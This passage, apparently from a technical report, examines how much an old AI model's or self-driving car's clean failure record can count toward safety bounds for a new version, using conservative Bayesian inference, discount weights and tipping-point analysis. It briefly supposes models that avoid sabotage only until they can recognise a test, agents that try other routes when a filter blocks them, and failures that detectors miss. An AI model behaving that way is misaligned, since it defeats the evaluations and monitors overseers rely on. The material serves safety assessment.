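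Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extend this to many kinds of change. The assessor states a probability φ that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one:

P(θ_new ≤ θ_old) = φ

The evidence for φ depends on the change. If engineers have fixed known defects, φ should reflect how often similar fixes have made a system worse. If they have added an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, the new system should fail only where the old one also failed, so φ can be very high. Salako and colleagues contrast this approach with IEC 61508, an international safety standard that accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions.

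With two systems, the worst prior covers pairs of failure rates. Suppose the assessor has 80% prior confidence that each system meets the target rate, and φ is 0.9. The worst prior then has four points:

| Old system's rate | New system's rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the target | At the target | 70% |
| Just above the claimed bound | The same | 10% |
| Zero | Just above the claimed bound | 10% |
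| Fails every time | At the target | 10% |

Under this prior, clean runs of the old system can, oddly, lower confidence in the new one. A single clean run does so by eliminating the last row, where the new system is good. Further clean runs raise confidence for a while because they make the second row less likely. But they also increase the probability of the third row, where the old system is perfect and the new one is not good enough. After enough clean runs, the third row holds nearly all the probability and confidence in the new system falls toward zero.

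The running example is already past the point where the old record helps. With a target of 1 in 100,000, adding the old model's 100,000 clean runs raises the new model's upper bound from 53 to 68 in 100,000. The bound rises because the no-worse-than belief lets all of the assessor's 10% doubt fall on the case where the old model was exceptionally good and so hard to match.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one, whatever the old system's true failure rate. Evidence that new development methods usually produce better systems supports only the weaker belief, because this particular old system may have turned out unusually well. Unconditional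 improvement suits a system that engineers have modified when analysis shows that the change makes it safer and the only doubt is whether the analysis is correct.

Under this belief, confidence rises steadily as the old record grows, and levels off at

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

where n is the number of clean runs of the new system. This is the single-system formula with φ in place of the prior confidence c. If there are no new runs, the limit is φ itself. A long old record can convince the assessor that the old system met its target, but it cannot show that the change was harmless.

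| Beliefs and evidence, with 3,000 clean new runs | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior, new runs only | 100 |
| 80% prior confidence in the target, new runs only | 53 |
| The same, with φ = 0.9 and 100,000 clean old runs | 68 |
| The same, with unconditional improvement and an unlimited clean old record | 26 |

Even the last of these is about nine times the 2.9 in 100,000 that complete pooling gives.

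### The August 2026 example

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the no-worse-than belief to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer driving in the same city. They count failures per scenario, a short sequence of traffic events, and want to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the new season.

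The assessor is 80% sure, for each season separately, that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor sets φ to 0.9 because difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old season and 9% in the new one, summer. These percentages make it plausible that summer is no worse, but the paper doesn't derive 0.9 from them.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then vary the number of clean scenarios, up to 1,000 in the old season and 500 in the new one:

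- With 500 old scenarios and no new ones, confidence in the claim is already above the prior 80%.
- With 200 new scenarios, confidence is 0.844 if there are no old ones. It rises to about 0.899 with 1,000 old ones and levels off.
- Overall, 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

That exchange rate is equivalent to a discount weight of about 0.12. The weight would be lower for a longer record, because each additional old scenario adds less.

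The reported confidence of 0.899 appears too high for the stated beliefs. The four-point prior in the earlier table satisfies all of them and gives 0.847 with 1,000 old and 200 new clean scenarios, and a worst-case figure can't be higher than the figure from a prior that the beliefs allow. Under the four-point prior, confidence also doesn't level off as old scenarios are added. It peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 and falls to 0.76 after 10,000. With 200 new scenarios, confidence would level off at 0.915 if improvement were unconditional, but that is a stronger belief than the paper states. The reported exchange rate between old and new scenarios is more consistent with this prior, which makes 1,000 old scenarios worth about 160 new ones when there are 200 new scenarios.

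The larger limitation for AI models is that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cover only a change in driving conditions and leave software updates to future work. An assessor can compare two seasons by counting rainy days and dark hours, but has no similar count for two versions of a trained model.

### Extrapolating the trend

An older approach, reliability growth modeling, does deal with software that keeps changing. It assumes that engineers fix faults as failures reveal them, fits a curve to the times between past failures, and extrapolates to predict the time until the next failure.

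Zhao and colleagues tested this on 51 months of public road testing by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The data covered 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the car. Waymo had reported monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month. They then used software that fits eight growth models to predict, after each disengagement, the median distance to the next one.

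Before trusting any model, they checked whether events it had given a 10% probability happened about 10% of the time, and did the same for other probabilities. Most of the models they compared were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model using its past errors removed most of the bias. Four of the five models they present then gave similar estimates of the median distance to the next disengagement, 7,000 to 8,000 miles, while the fifth remained too optimistic.

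A growth model with an excellent forecasting record can still be wrong about the latest update. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update could break the trend and sharply raise the failure rate, and the model's estimates wouldn't reflect this until the next failure. They recommend growth models for planning tests of frequent events, and conservative Bayesian inference for safety claims about rare ones. *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a review of research on software reliability, similarly found no method for calculating it that improves on worst-case models.

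A disengagement rate can fall for reasons other than better software. In a set of safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note that the lowest rate of any manufacturer in California fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. But manufacturers may have driven on easier roads or reported fewer of the disengagements they considered unnecessary, and drivers may have come to trust the cars more.

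### Do earlier versions of a learned component count?

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that test results can support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. For machine-learning components, they think using data from earlier versions is "likely to be infeasible" because nobody can explain the models well enough. An engineer can often show which parts of conventional software an update leaves unchanged, but retraining may change a model's behavior anywhere.

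Later work has softened this view without refuting it. In a 2022 paper on cars that rely on machine learning, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues argue that developers can't practically repeat a full test program for every version. Their method still needs a reason to think that the change improved safety, and they warn that a change meant to improve performance may not provide one. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* states that any software update can reduce how well past safety data predict the future.

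The 2021 view seems too strict for some changes and about right for others. If a developer leaves an AI model unchanged and adds a filter that can only block its outputs, the old system should also have had most of the new system's failures. A high φ is then reasonable, although an AI agent may react to being blocked by trying something else. Retraining the model gives no such assurance, and most new versions involve retraining.

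The old record also has to be detailed enough to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An AI developer has a similar problem if its old logs record only "flagged" or "not flagged".

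### Is φ easier to justify than a discount weight?

A skeptic could object that conservative Bayesian inference only replaces one unsupported number with others. Instead of a discount weight, the assessor has to choose φ, a target rate, and the prior confidence in that rate. If the old model's record influences either of the last two choices, it can be counted twice. For example, an assessor who is 80% sure of the target because the old model did well uses the same evidence again when updating on the old model's clean runs.

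A developer can use past releases to help estimate φ by counting how often earlier updates of the same kind made a failure more common. Past releases can also help estimate the typical change between versions in a hierarchical model.

However, none of the counts available for AI models supports a φ as high as the 0.9 in the driving example, where the vehicle didn't change at all. In the four categories of disallowed output tabulated earlier for GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, the rate rose in 8 of 12 version changes, which suggests a φ of about a third. The earlier comparisons of undesirable traits such as sycophancy suggest a φ of 0.87 across major versions and 0.55 across smaller steps. These counts are small and the behaviors are mostly mild, so they are only a rough guide.

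Salako and colleagues show that under the basic no-worse-than belief, φ has no effect on the result when it is below the prior confidence in the target. Above that level, the result can be extremely sensitive to φ. The table assumes unconditional improvement, an unlimited clean record for the old model, 3,000 clean runs of the new one, and 80% prior confidence in a target of 1 in 100,000.

| φ | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
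|---|---|
| 0.80 | 53 |
| 0.85 | 41 |
| 0.90 | 26 |
| 0.94 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 |

Raising φ from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the bound 26-fold. At 0.95, the assessor's doubt about the change is no larger than the 5% the bound allows, so the old record is enough without any testing of the new model. Few people could say whether their confidence in an update is 90% or 95%, and a developer that wanted a low bound would have a reason to choose the higher figure.

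φ does have one real advantage over a fixed discount weight. With a fixed weight, a longer clean record always lowers the bound further. With unconditional improvement, the old record's contribution stops at a level that depends on the stated doubt about the change, however many runs the developer has logged. This makes φ a better way to express the worry that a new version may differ from its predecessors.

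φ is still a guess for the failures that matter most, because developers have seen too little sabotage to count how often an update made it more common. φ also covers only whether the new model is worse. To rely on the old model's record even if the new model is worse, an assessor needs a separate limit on how much worse it could be.

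## Can a weight be justified when the size of the change is unknown?

An old model's record measures the old model's failure rate. It doesn't measure how much the rate changed when the developer replaced that model, and making the record longer doesn't help. Write the new rate as

θ_new = r × θ_old

where r is the size of the change. The probability of the old data depends only on θ_old, so every value of r fits those data equally well. If an analyst's beliefs about r don't depend on θ_old, they will be the same after 100 million old runs as they were before the first. In statistical terms, the old data do not identify r.

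Suppose analysts agree that the old model fails once in 100,000 runs but don't know whether the new one fails at the same rate or twenty times as often. Only new runs can help. The probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is 97% if the rate is unchanged and 55% if it has risen twentyfold, so a test with no failures multiplies the odds that the rate is unchanged by only 1.8. A much longer test would settle the question by measuring the new rate directly, but then the analysts would hardly need the old record.

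### Counting version changes instead of runs

The sample size for r is the number of past version changes. Suppose a developer has made ten changes and none was a break that made the old record irrelevant. If every change has the same independent chance p of being a break, the probability of ten without one is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is 0.26. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next change is a break could therefore be as high as 26%. The developer would need 59 changes without a break to lower that limit to 5%. With only three changes, as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the limit would be 63%.

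The 26% is an upper limit on the chance that the next change is a break. A uniform prior on p gives an estimate of 1 in 12, but even this smaller chance greatly raises the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate. The bound is 2.9 in 100,000 with complete pooling, 17 in 100,000 if a 1 in 12 chance of a break remains after the model's 3,000 clean runs, and 55 in 100,000 if a 26% chance remains.

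The method determines how much doubt about the old record remains after a short clean test. With an ordinary mixture prior that has a uniform component, almost none remains. To prevent this, Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, propose dividing the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the new data favor using the old record, by the largest value it could take for any new data. The weight on the old record can then fall if the records conflict, but it can never rise above its starting value.

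In the running example, with a starting weight of 0.9, this method keeps the weight at 0.9 if the 3,000 new runs produce no failures, and gives an upper bound of 23 in 100,000. One failure would cut the weight to 0.21. Three would cut it to about 0.0002, and the estimated failure rate would be 133 in 100,000, the same as without borrowing. The method seems much better than an ordinary mixture, but the analyst still has to choose the starting weight.

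The count of past changes is also useful only if those changes are comparable to the next one. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats every edited prompt, upgraded tool or swapped model as a new version. A developer who counted this way might have a hundred changes without a break, which would put the limit at 3%. That limit would be reasonable for another prompt edit but a poor guide to a newly trained model. The developer must also have been able to detect a break. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, the developer could easily miss a tenfold rise and wrongly count the change that caused it as harmless.

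### What a limit on the change is worth

Suppose the analyst can defend a limit k, so that the new model fails at most k times as often as the old one. If the new rate is θ, the old rate is then at least θ/k. With n clean new runs and n0 clean old ones, the probability of seeing no failures in either record is at most about

e^(−nθ) × e^(−n0·θ/k) = e^(−θ(n + n0/k))

This probability falls to 5% when θ is 3/(n + n0/k), so that value is the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate. A power prior with a uniform initial prior and a weight of a0 = 1/k gives nearly the same bound.

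| Limit on the increase, k | Equivalent weight, 1/k | Old runs counted | Upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse) | 1 | 100,000 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 23 |
| 33 | 0.03 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 75 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |

For clean records, applying a discount weight of 0.1, so that each old run counts as a tenth of a run, gives the same bound as assuming that the new model is at most ten times worse than the old one.

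A power prior with a weight of 0.1 matches an allowance for a tenfold increase in the failure rate only when the old model had no failures. If the old model had failed ten times in 100,000 runs, allowing for a tenfold increase would mean counting ten failures in 10,000 runs, whereas the power prior would count only one failure in 10,000.

The 5% error allowance also covers luck in both models' records. If k = 10 and the new model fails 25 times in 100,000 runs, its predecessor must fail at least 2.5 times in 100,000. The predecessor would then have at most an 8% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure, and the new model has a 47% chance of completing 3,000, so both records would be clean less than 4% of the time. In the earlier simulations, the old model's clean record was fixed, so the same bound of 23 in 100,000 held only 53% of the time at this failure rate.

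A limit on r is a strong assumption because the bound keeps falling as the old record grows, whereas in a hierarchical model τ caps the value of an old record. Any doubt about k therefore has to enter the calculation separately. An analyst who is 98% sure that k is at most 10 can reserve 2% of the permitted 5% error for being wrong about k and leave 3% for chance, which raises the bound from 23 to 27 in 100,000. A doubt of 5% or more would use up all of the permitted error. Showing with 95% confidence that the doubt is no more than 2% would take 149 past changes that all stayed within the limit, so ten are far too few.

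### Failures that nobody notices

All these bounds assume that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, at random and at the same rate in both models, the bound is multiplied by 1/d, as with a single record. With k = 10 and d = 0.1, the bound rises from 23 to 230 in 100,000.

However, detectors don't miss failures at random. A filter that looks for deleted files will catch nearly all deletions but perhaps no subtle changes to the files' contents. For failures the filter can't recognize, d is zero, so 103,000 clean runs provide no evidence about how often they occur. Pooling can't help when neither version's auditors can detect these failures.

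Fixing observed failures makes this worse. Suppose a model fails in 20 of every 100,000 runs, and the detector catches only the obvious failures, which are half of the total. The developer trains the model on the detected failures, which removes 95% of the obvious ones and none of the others. The true rate falls to 10.5 in 100,000, but the model now has a 61% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a detected failure. After such a result, an auditor who still assumes that the detector catches half of all failures would put the upper bound at 6 in 100,000, which is below the true rate. The detector now catches only about one failure in 21, so the correct bound is 63 in 100,000. If the next model has the same hidden failures, pooling its clean runs with these will lower the bound further and make it more misleading.

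In their study of driving logs, Salako and Muhammad recommend judging each case by a standard that doesn't depend on the safety monitor's output. For example, if the monitor brakes, an analyst uses data from before the braking to work out what would have happened without it. However, they leave uncertainty in these judgments out of their model. An AI developer could estimate d by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the detector finds, but planted failures will resemble the ones people already know about.

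### Choosing a prior on the change

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still choose a weight. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, and ignoring the old record is also a judgment about r, because it treats even enormous increases as plausible. A prior on r makes the judgment explicit so others can criticize it, and it can be centered above 1 if the analyst suspects the new model is worse. Similarly, the FDA's draft guidance lets a clinical trial sponsor add a bias parameter for the expected difference between old and new results.

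A prior based on an old model's record doesn't have to get stronger as that record grows. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) builds a deliberately weak prior for a model's score on a new test from public results on other tests. It gives every benchmark equal influence on the prior's mean, so a large table of results can't dominate just by its size, and it sets the prior's strength separately. A developer could likewise use an old model's failure rate as a starting estimate and give it the weight of perhaps a few hundred runs.

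Old data can never correct a bad prior on r, whereas in most Bayesian analyses people who start with different priors come to agree as data accumulate. Suppose two analysts both know that the old rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and both take "no change" as their median. One thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate has more than tripled, and the other thinks there is a 5% chance that it has risen more than a hundredfold. After 3,000 clean new runs, their upper bounds are about 2.9 and 15 in 100,000, respectively. More old runs would not bring these bounds closer together, because both analysts already know the old rate exactly.

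Incentives are also a problem. The FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results of the trials to be borrowed. An AI developer has usually watched the old model for months, knows its record is reassuring and wants to release the next one. A subjective prior seems reasonable for a developer's own decision, but it gives a skeptical outsider little reason to agree.

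### Reporting only the worst case

An assessor can keep every prior that fits the evidence instead of choosing one. Imprecise probability takes this approach, representing a belief as a range of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support a single number. Salako and Muhammad (2025) call the set of priors consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs a credal set. They distinguish a conservative analysis, which checks whether the worst answer from any prior in the set is acceptable, from a robust analysis, which measures the gap between the best and worst answers.

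The range can also show when the old and new data conflict, but only if the set includes priors of different strengths. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) recommends varying both the prior's mean and its effective sample size. Suppose the priors for the new AI model all count as 50,000 runs and have means between 1 and 10 in 100,000. The estimated failure rate then ranges from 0.9 to 9.4 in 100,000 after a clean test, and from 6.6 to 15 after three new failures. Both ranges are equally wide, although the three failures contradict every prior in the set. If the effective sample size can also vary from 1,000 to 50,000, the range becomes 0.25 to 9.4 after the clean test and 6.6 to 78 after the three failures, so the conflict makes the range much wider.

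The best argument for reporting only worst cases is a mathematical result that Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) apply to a very similar problem in *Adapting to Misspecification*. They combine a precise but possibly biased estimate, which corresponds to the pooled records, with a less precise but unbiased one, which corresponds to the new record. If nobody can put a limit on the bias, any confidence interval that keeps its stated coverage must be, on average, about as long as the interval from the unbiased estimate alone, even when the bias happens to be zero. The result assumes normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation for zero failures. Still, without outside knowledge of the change, an always-valid bound probably can't be much tighter than the one from new runs alone.

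Point estimates are less constrained. Armstrong and colleagues compare each method with an oracle estimator, which is given the largest possible bias, and choose a method whose error stays within a small multiple of the oracle's. In a study of how newspapers affect voter turnout, their best method's mean squared error is at most 44% above the oracle's, while testing for a difference and then pooling can be 118% above it. But they warn that such methods can be badly biased when the old data are far more precise than the new, because the methods then rely heavily on the old data in case the bias is zero. For a simple version of their method, the largest possible reduction in error exceeds the largest possible increase only if pooling makes the estimate no more than about seven times as precise. In the running example, pooling multiplies the number of runs by 34.

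A worst-case analysis with no limit on r gives the old record no weight. To use that record, the assessor has to add a limit, such as k or a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, and there is as little evidence for either as there is for a prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also object that discarding old evidence altogether wastes information and increases the testing needed. This objection is strong for cars, which have to drive millions of miles, but weaker for AI models, which can complete thousands of test runs in an hour.

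Borrowing between new models may be easier to defend than borrowing from an old one. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that the limit on gaining power from old data doesn't fully apply to basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once. In these trials, no single test is best against every pattern of results, so borrowing between diseases can sometimes help. A developer that tests several variants of a new model together is in a similar position, although it would still need to check the false-positive rate.

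### Past changes as a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases whose frequencies serve as a guide to the next one. Economists use past structural breaks as a reference class for future ones. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) estimates how large past breaks were and how long the periods between them lasted, then averages its forecasts over the new breaks that might occur. The paper applies this method to interest rates on US Treasury bills.

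An AI developer could start by justifying a particular k with a simpler calculation, which assumes only that past changes and the next one are exchangeable. With ten past changes, the next is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest increase so far. Setting k to the largest past increase would therefore leave a 9% chance that the next change exceeds it. With 19 past changes, the chance would be 5%, and it would keep falling with each release.

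The new model's upper bound depends on which changes the analyst includes. Across hateful content, violence and violent wrongdoing, the largest increase from one GPT version to the next was 3.3-fold, which would give a bound of 9.1 in 100,000. Adding extremism raises the largest increase to 20-fold and the bound to 37 in 100,000, although that increase may be partly chance. The figures come from only three releases, so they are far from independent.

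No way of choosing the class is neutral. The next model might belong with all version changes, with major versions only, or with changes that gave a model new tools, and the frequencies differ between these groups. A developer could partly address this by following the FDA's guidance on patient subgroups, which suggests including the known reasons for differences as factors in the statistical model and treating only what remains as exchangeable. For example, the developer could adjust for the increase in training compute. With ten past changes, though, it could adjust for at most one or two such factors.

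*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In the same way, a series of clean records fits both "these models don't commit sabotage" and "these models don't commit sabotage until they can reliably recognize a test". More runs of the old models can't distinguish the two. Reynolds recommends varying the conditions that might matter, which here would mean testing whether behavior changes when a model has less reason to suspect a test.

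Patterns across AI models have stopped holding before. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. A stable average can also hide large changes in individual results. In another dataset Reynolds discusses, adding irrelevant text to test questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. An unchanged overall failure rate is therefore only weak evidence that a particular kind of failure is as rare as before.

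Past changes are probably the best available evidence when the misbehavior is common and mild and developers measure it on every version. There are no past increases in sabotage to rank, because every count is zero.

### Using the old record only to design tests

Some safety researchers would give the old record no numerical weight. Bloomfield and colleagues took this view of machine-learning components in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' work on Waymo's road tests, also argues against basing safety decisions directly on extrapolated trends. Reynolds reaches a similar conclusion using an invented case in which a law firm tests an AI research assistant. The firm's results support using the tested version, but it is "unresolved" whether they apply to a later version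 until someone tests that version. The firm can make its approval conditional on retesting after specified updates.

This position is appealing because a mistaken assumption does less damage. If testers use old failures to decide where to look and the new model fails somewhere else, they lose some efficiency, but they haven't credited the new model with 100,000 runs it never made.

A developer that wants credit for targeting its tests at risky uses must still make an assumption about how the model changed. Suppose the old model's near misses came mostly from 1% of its uses, such as long jobs with permission to delete files, and the developer does half of its 3,000 runs on those uses. If all the runs are clean, failures in those uses can add at most 2 in 100,000 to the overall rate. But the other 99% of uses now have only 1,500 runs, so the bound on the overall rate doubles to about 200 in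 100,000. The developer can use the lower figure for the overall risk only if the new model's failures are concentrated in the same uses as the old model's.

A developer could also compare the new model with the old one without pooling their records. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this for AI agents by calculating the probability that a new version's pass rate is lower than the old version's by more than a chosen margin. With uniform priors and no margin, its formula gives a 97% probability that the new model in the running example is worse, although neither model has failed. At a 5% threshold, the new model would fail the comparison only because it has completed fewer runs. With a margin of 10 in 100,000, the probability is 72% and the result is inconclusive. The new model would need about 27,500 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, compared with 30,000 to show a failure rate below 10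 in 100,000 without any old record. A baseline helps detect when a common failure has become more common, but it saves very little testing when failures are rare.

Giving the old record no weight is the easiest position to defend when more testing could settle a release decision. It is less satisfactory when the failure is too rare for any practical test to measure. The formal bound is then so high that people will fall back on the old record anyway and weigh it informally, as developers do in their risk reports.

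### Finding the weight at which the decision changes

A developer can report its evidence well without settling this disagreement by showing the result for every weight from 0 to 1 and identifying the weight at which the decision would change. Medical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. According to *NP-LEAP* (2026), it has become common in regulatory submissions that borrow outside data, and the FDA's draft guidance asks sponsors to report results under different degrees of borrowing.

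If neither record contains a failure and the highest acceptable failure rate is T, the bound is low enough when n + a0·n0 is at least 3/T. The weight a0 must therefore be at least (3/T − n)/n0. The decision still holds if the failure rate rose between versions by a factor of up to 1 divided by that minimum weight.

| Highest acceptable rate, per 100,000 | Weight needed | Largest tolerable increase | Clean new runs needed without borrowing |
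|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 33-fold | 6,000 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.3-fold | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.7-fold | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.8-fold | 60,000 |
| 2 | None is enough | – | 150,000 |

At a limit of 50 in 100,000, the developer only has to argue that the new model is no more than 33 times worse than the old one, and many skeptics might accept that. At a limit of 5 in 100,000, the new model can be no more than 1.8 times worse. GPT versions typically differ by about that much in their rate of hateful content, so no one should rely on the old record for that decision.

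The analysis also has to allow for missed failures. If auditors notice only half of them in both models, the weight needed for a limit of 50 rises from 0.03 to 0.09, and the tolerable increase falls from 33-fold to 11-fold. Each kind of failure needs its own calculation. In *NP-LEAP*'s medical example, the result changed when survival was measured at 24 months instead of 12, probably because the old and new control patients differed early on but not later.

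The last column of the table shows how many new runs without a failure would make the weight irrelevant to the decision. For a limit of 10 in 100,000, the developer needs 27,000 runs beyond the 3,000 it already has. It should plan for more, because a model that fails once in 100,000 runs on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. After one failure, the total required rises from 30,000 runs to about 47,000.

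It takes many more runs before the weight stops mattering to the estimate itself. The new model would need 100,000 clean runs before the bounds from complete pooling and no pooling were within a factor of two of each other, and a million before they were within about 10%. A developer that sets the acceptable rate before seeing the results can therefore stop arguing about the weight long before the estimates converge.

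For a limit of 1 in 10 million, the new model would need 30 million clean runs, and the old model's 100,000 would make almost no difference at any weight. If the old model had a billion clean runs, the decision would depend almost entirely on whether the new model could be more than about 33 times worse, and 3,000 new runs could provide very little evidence about that.
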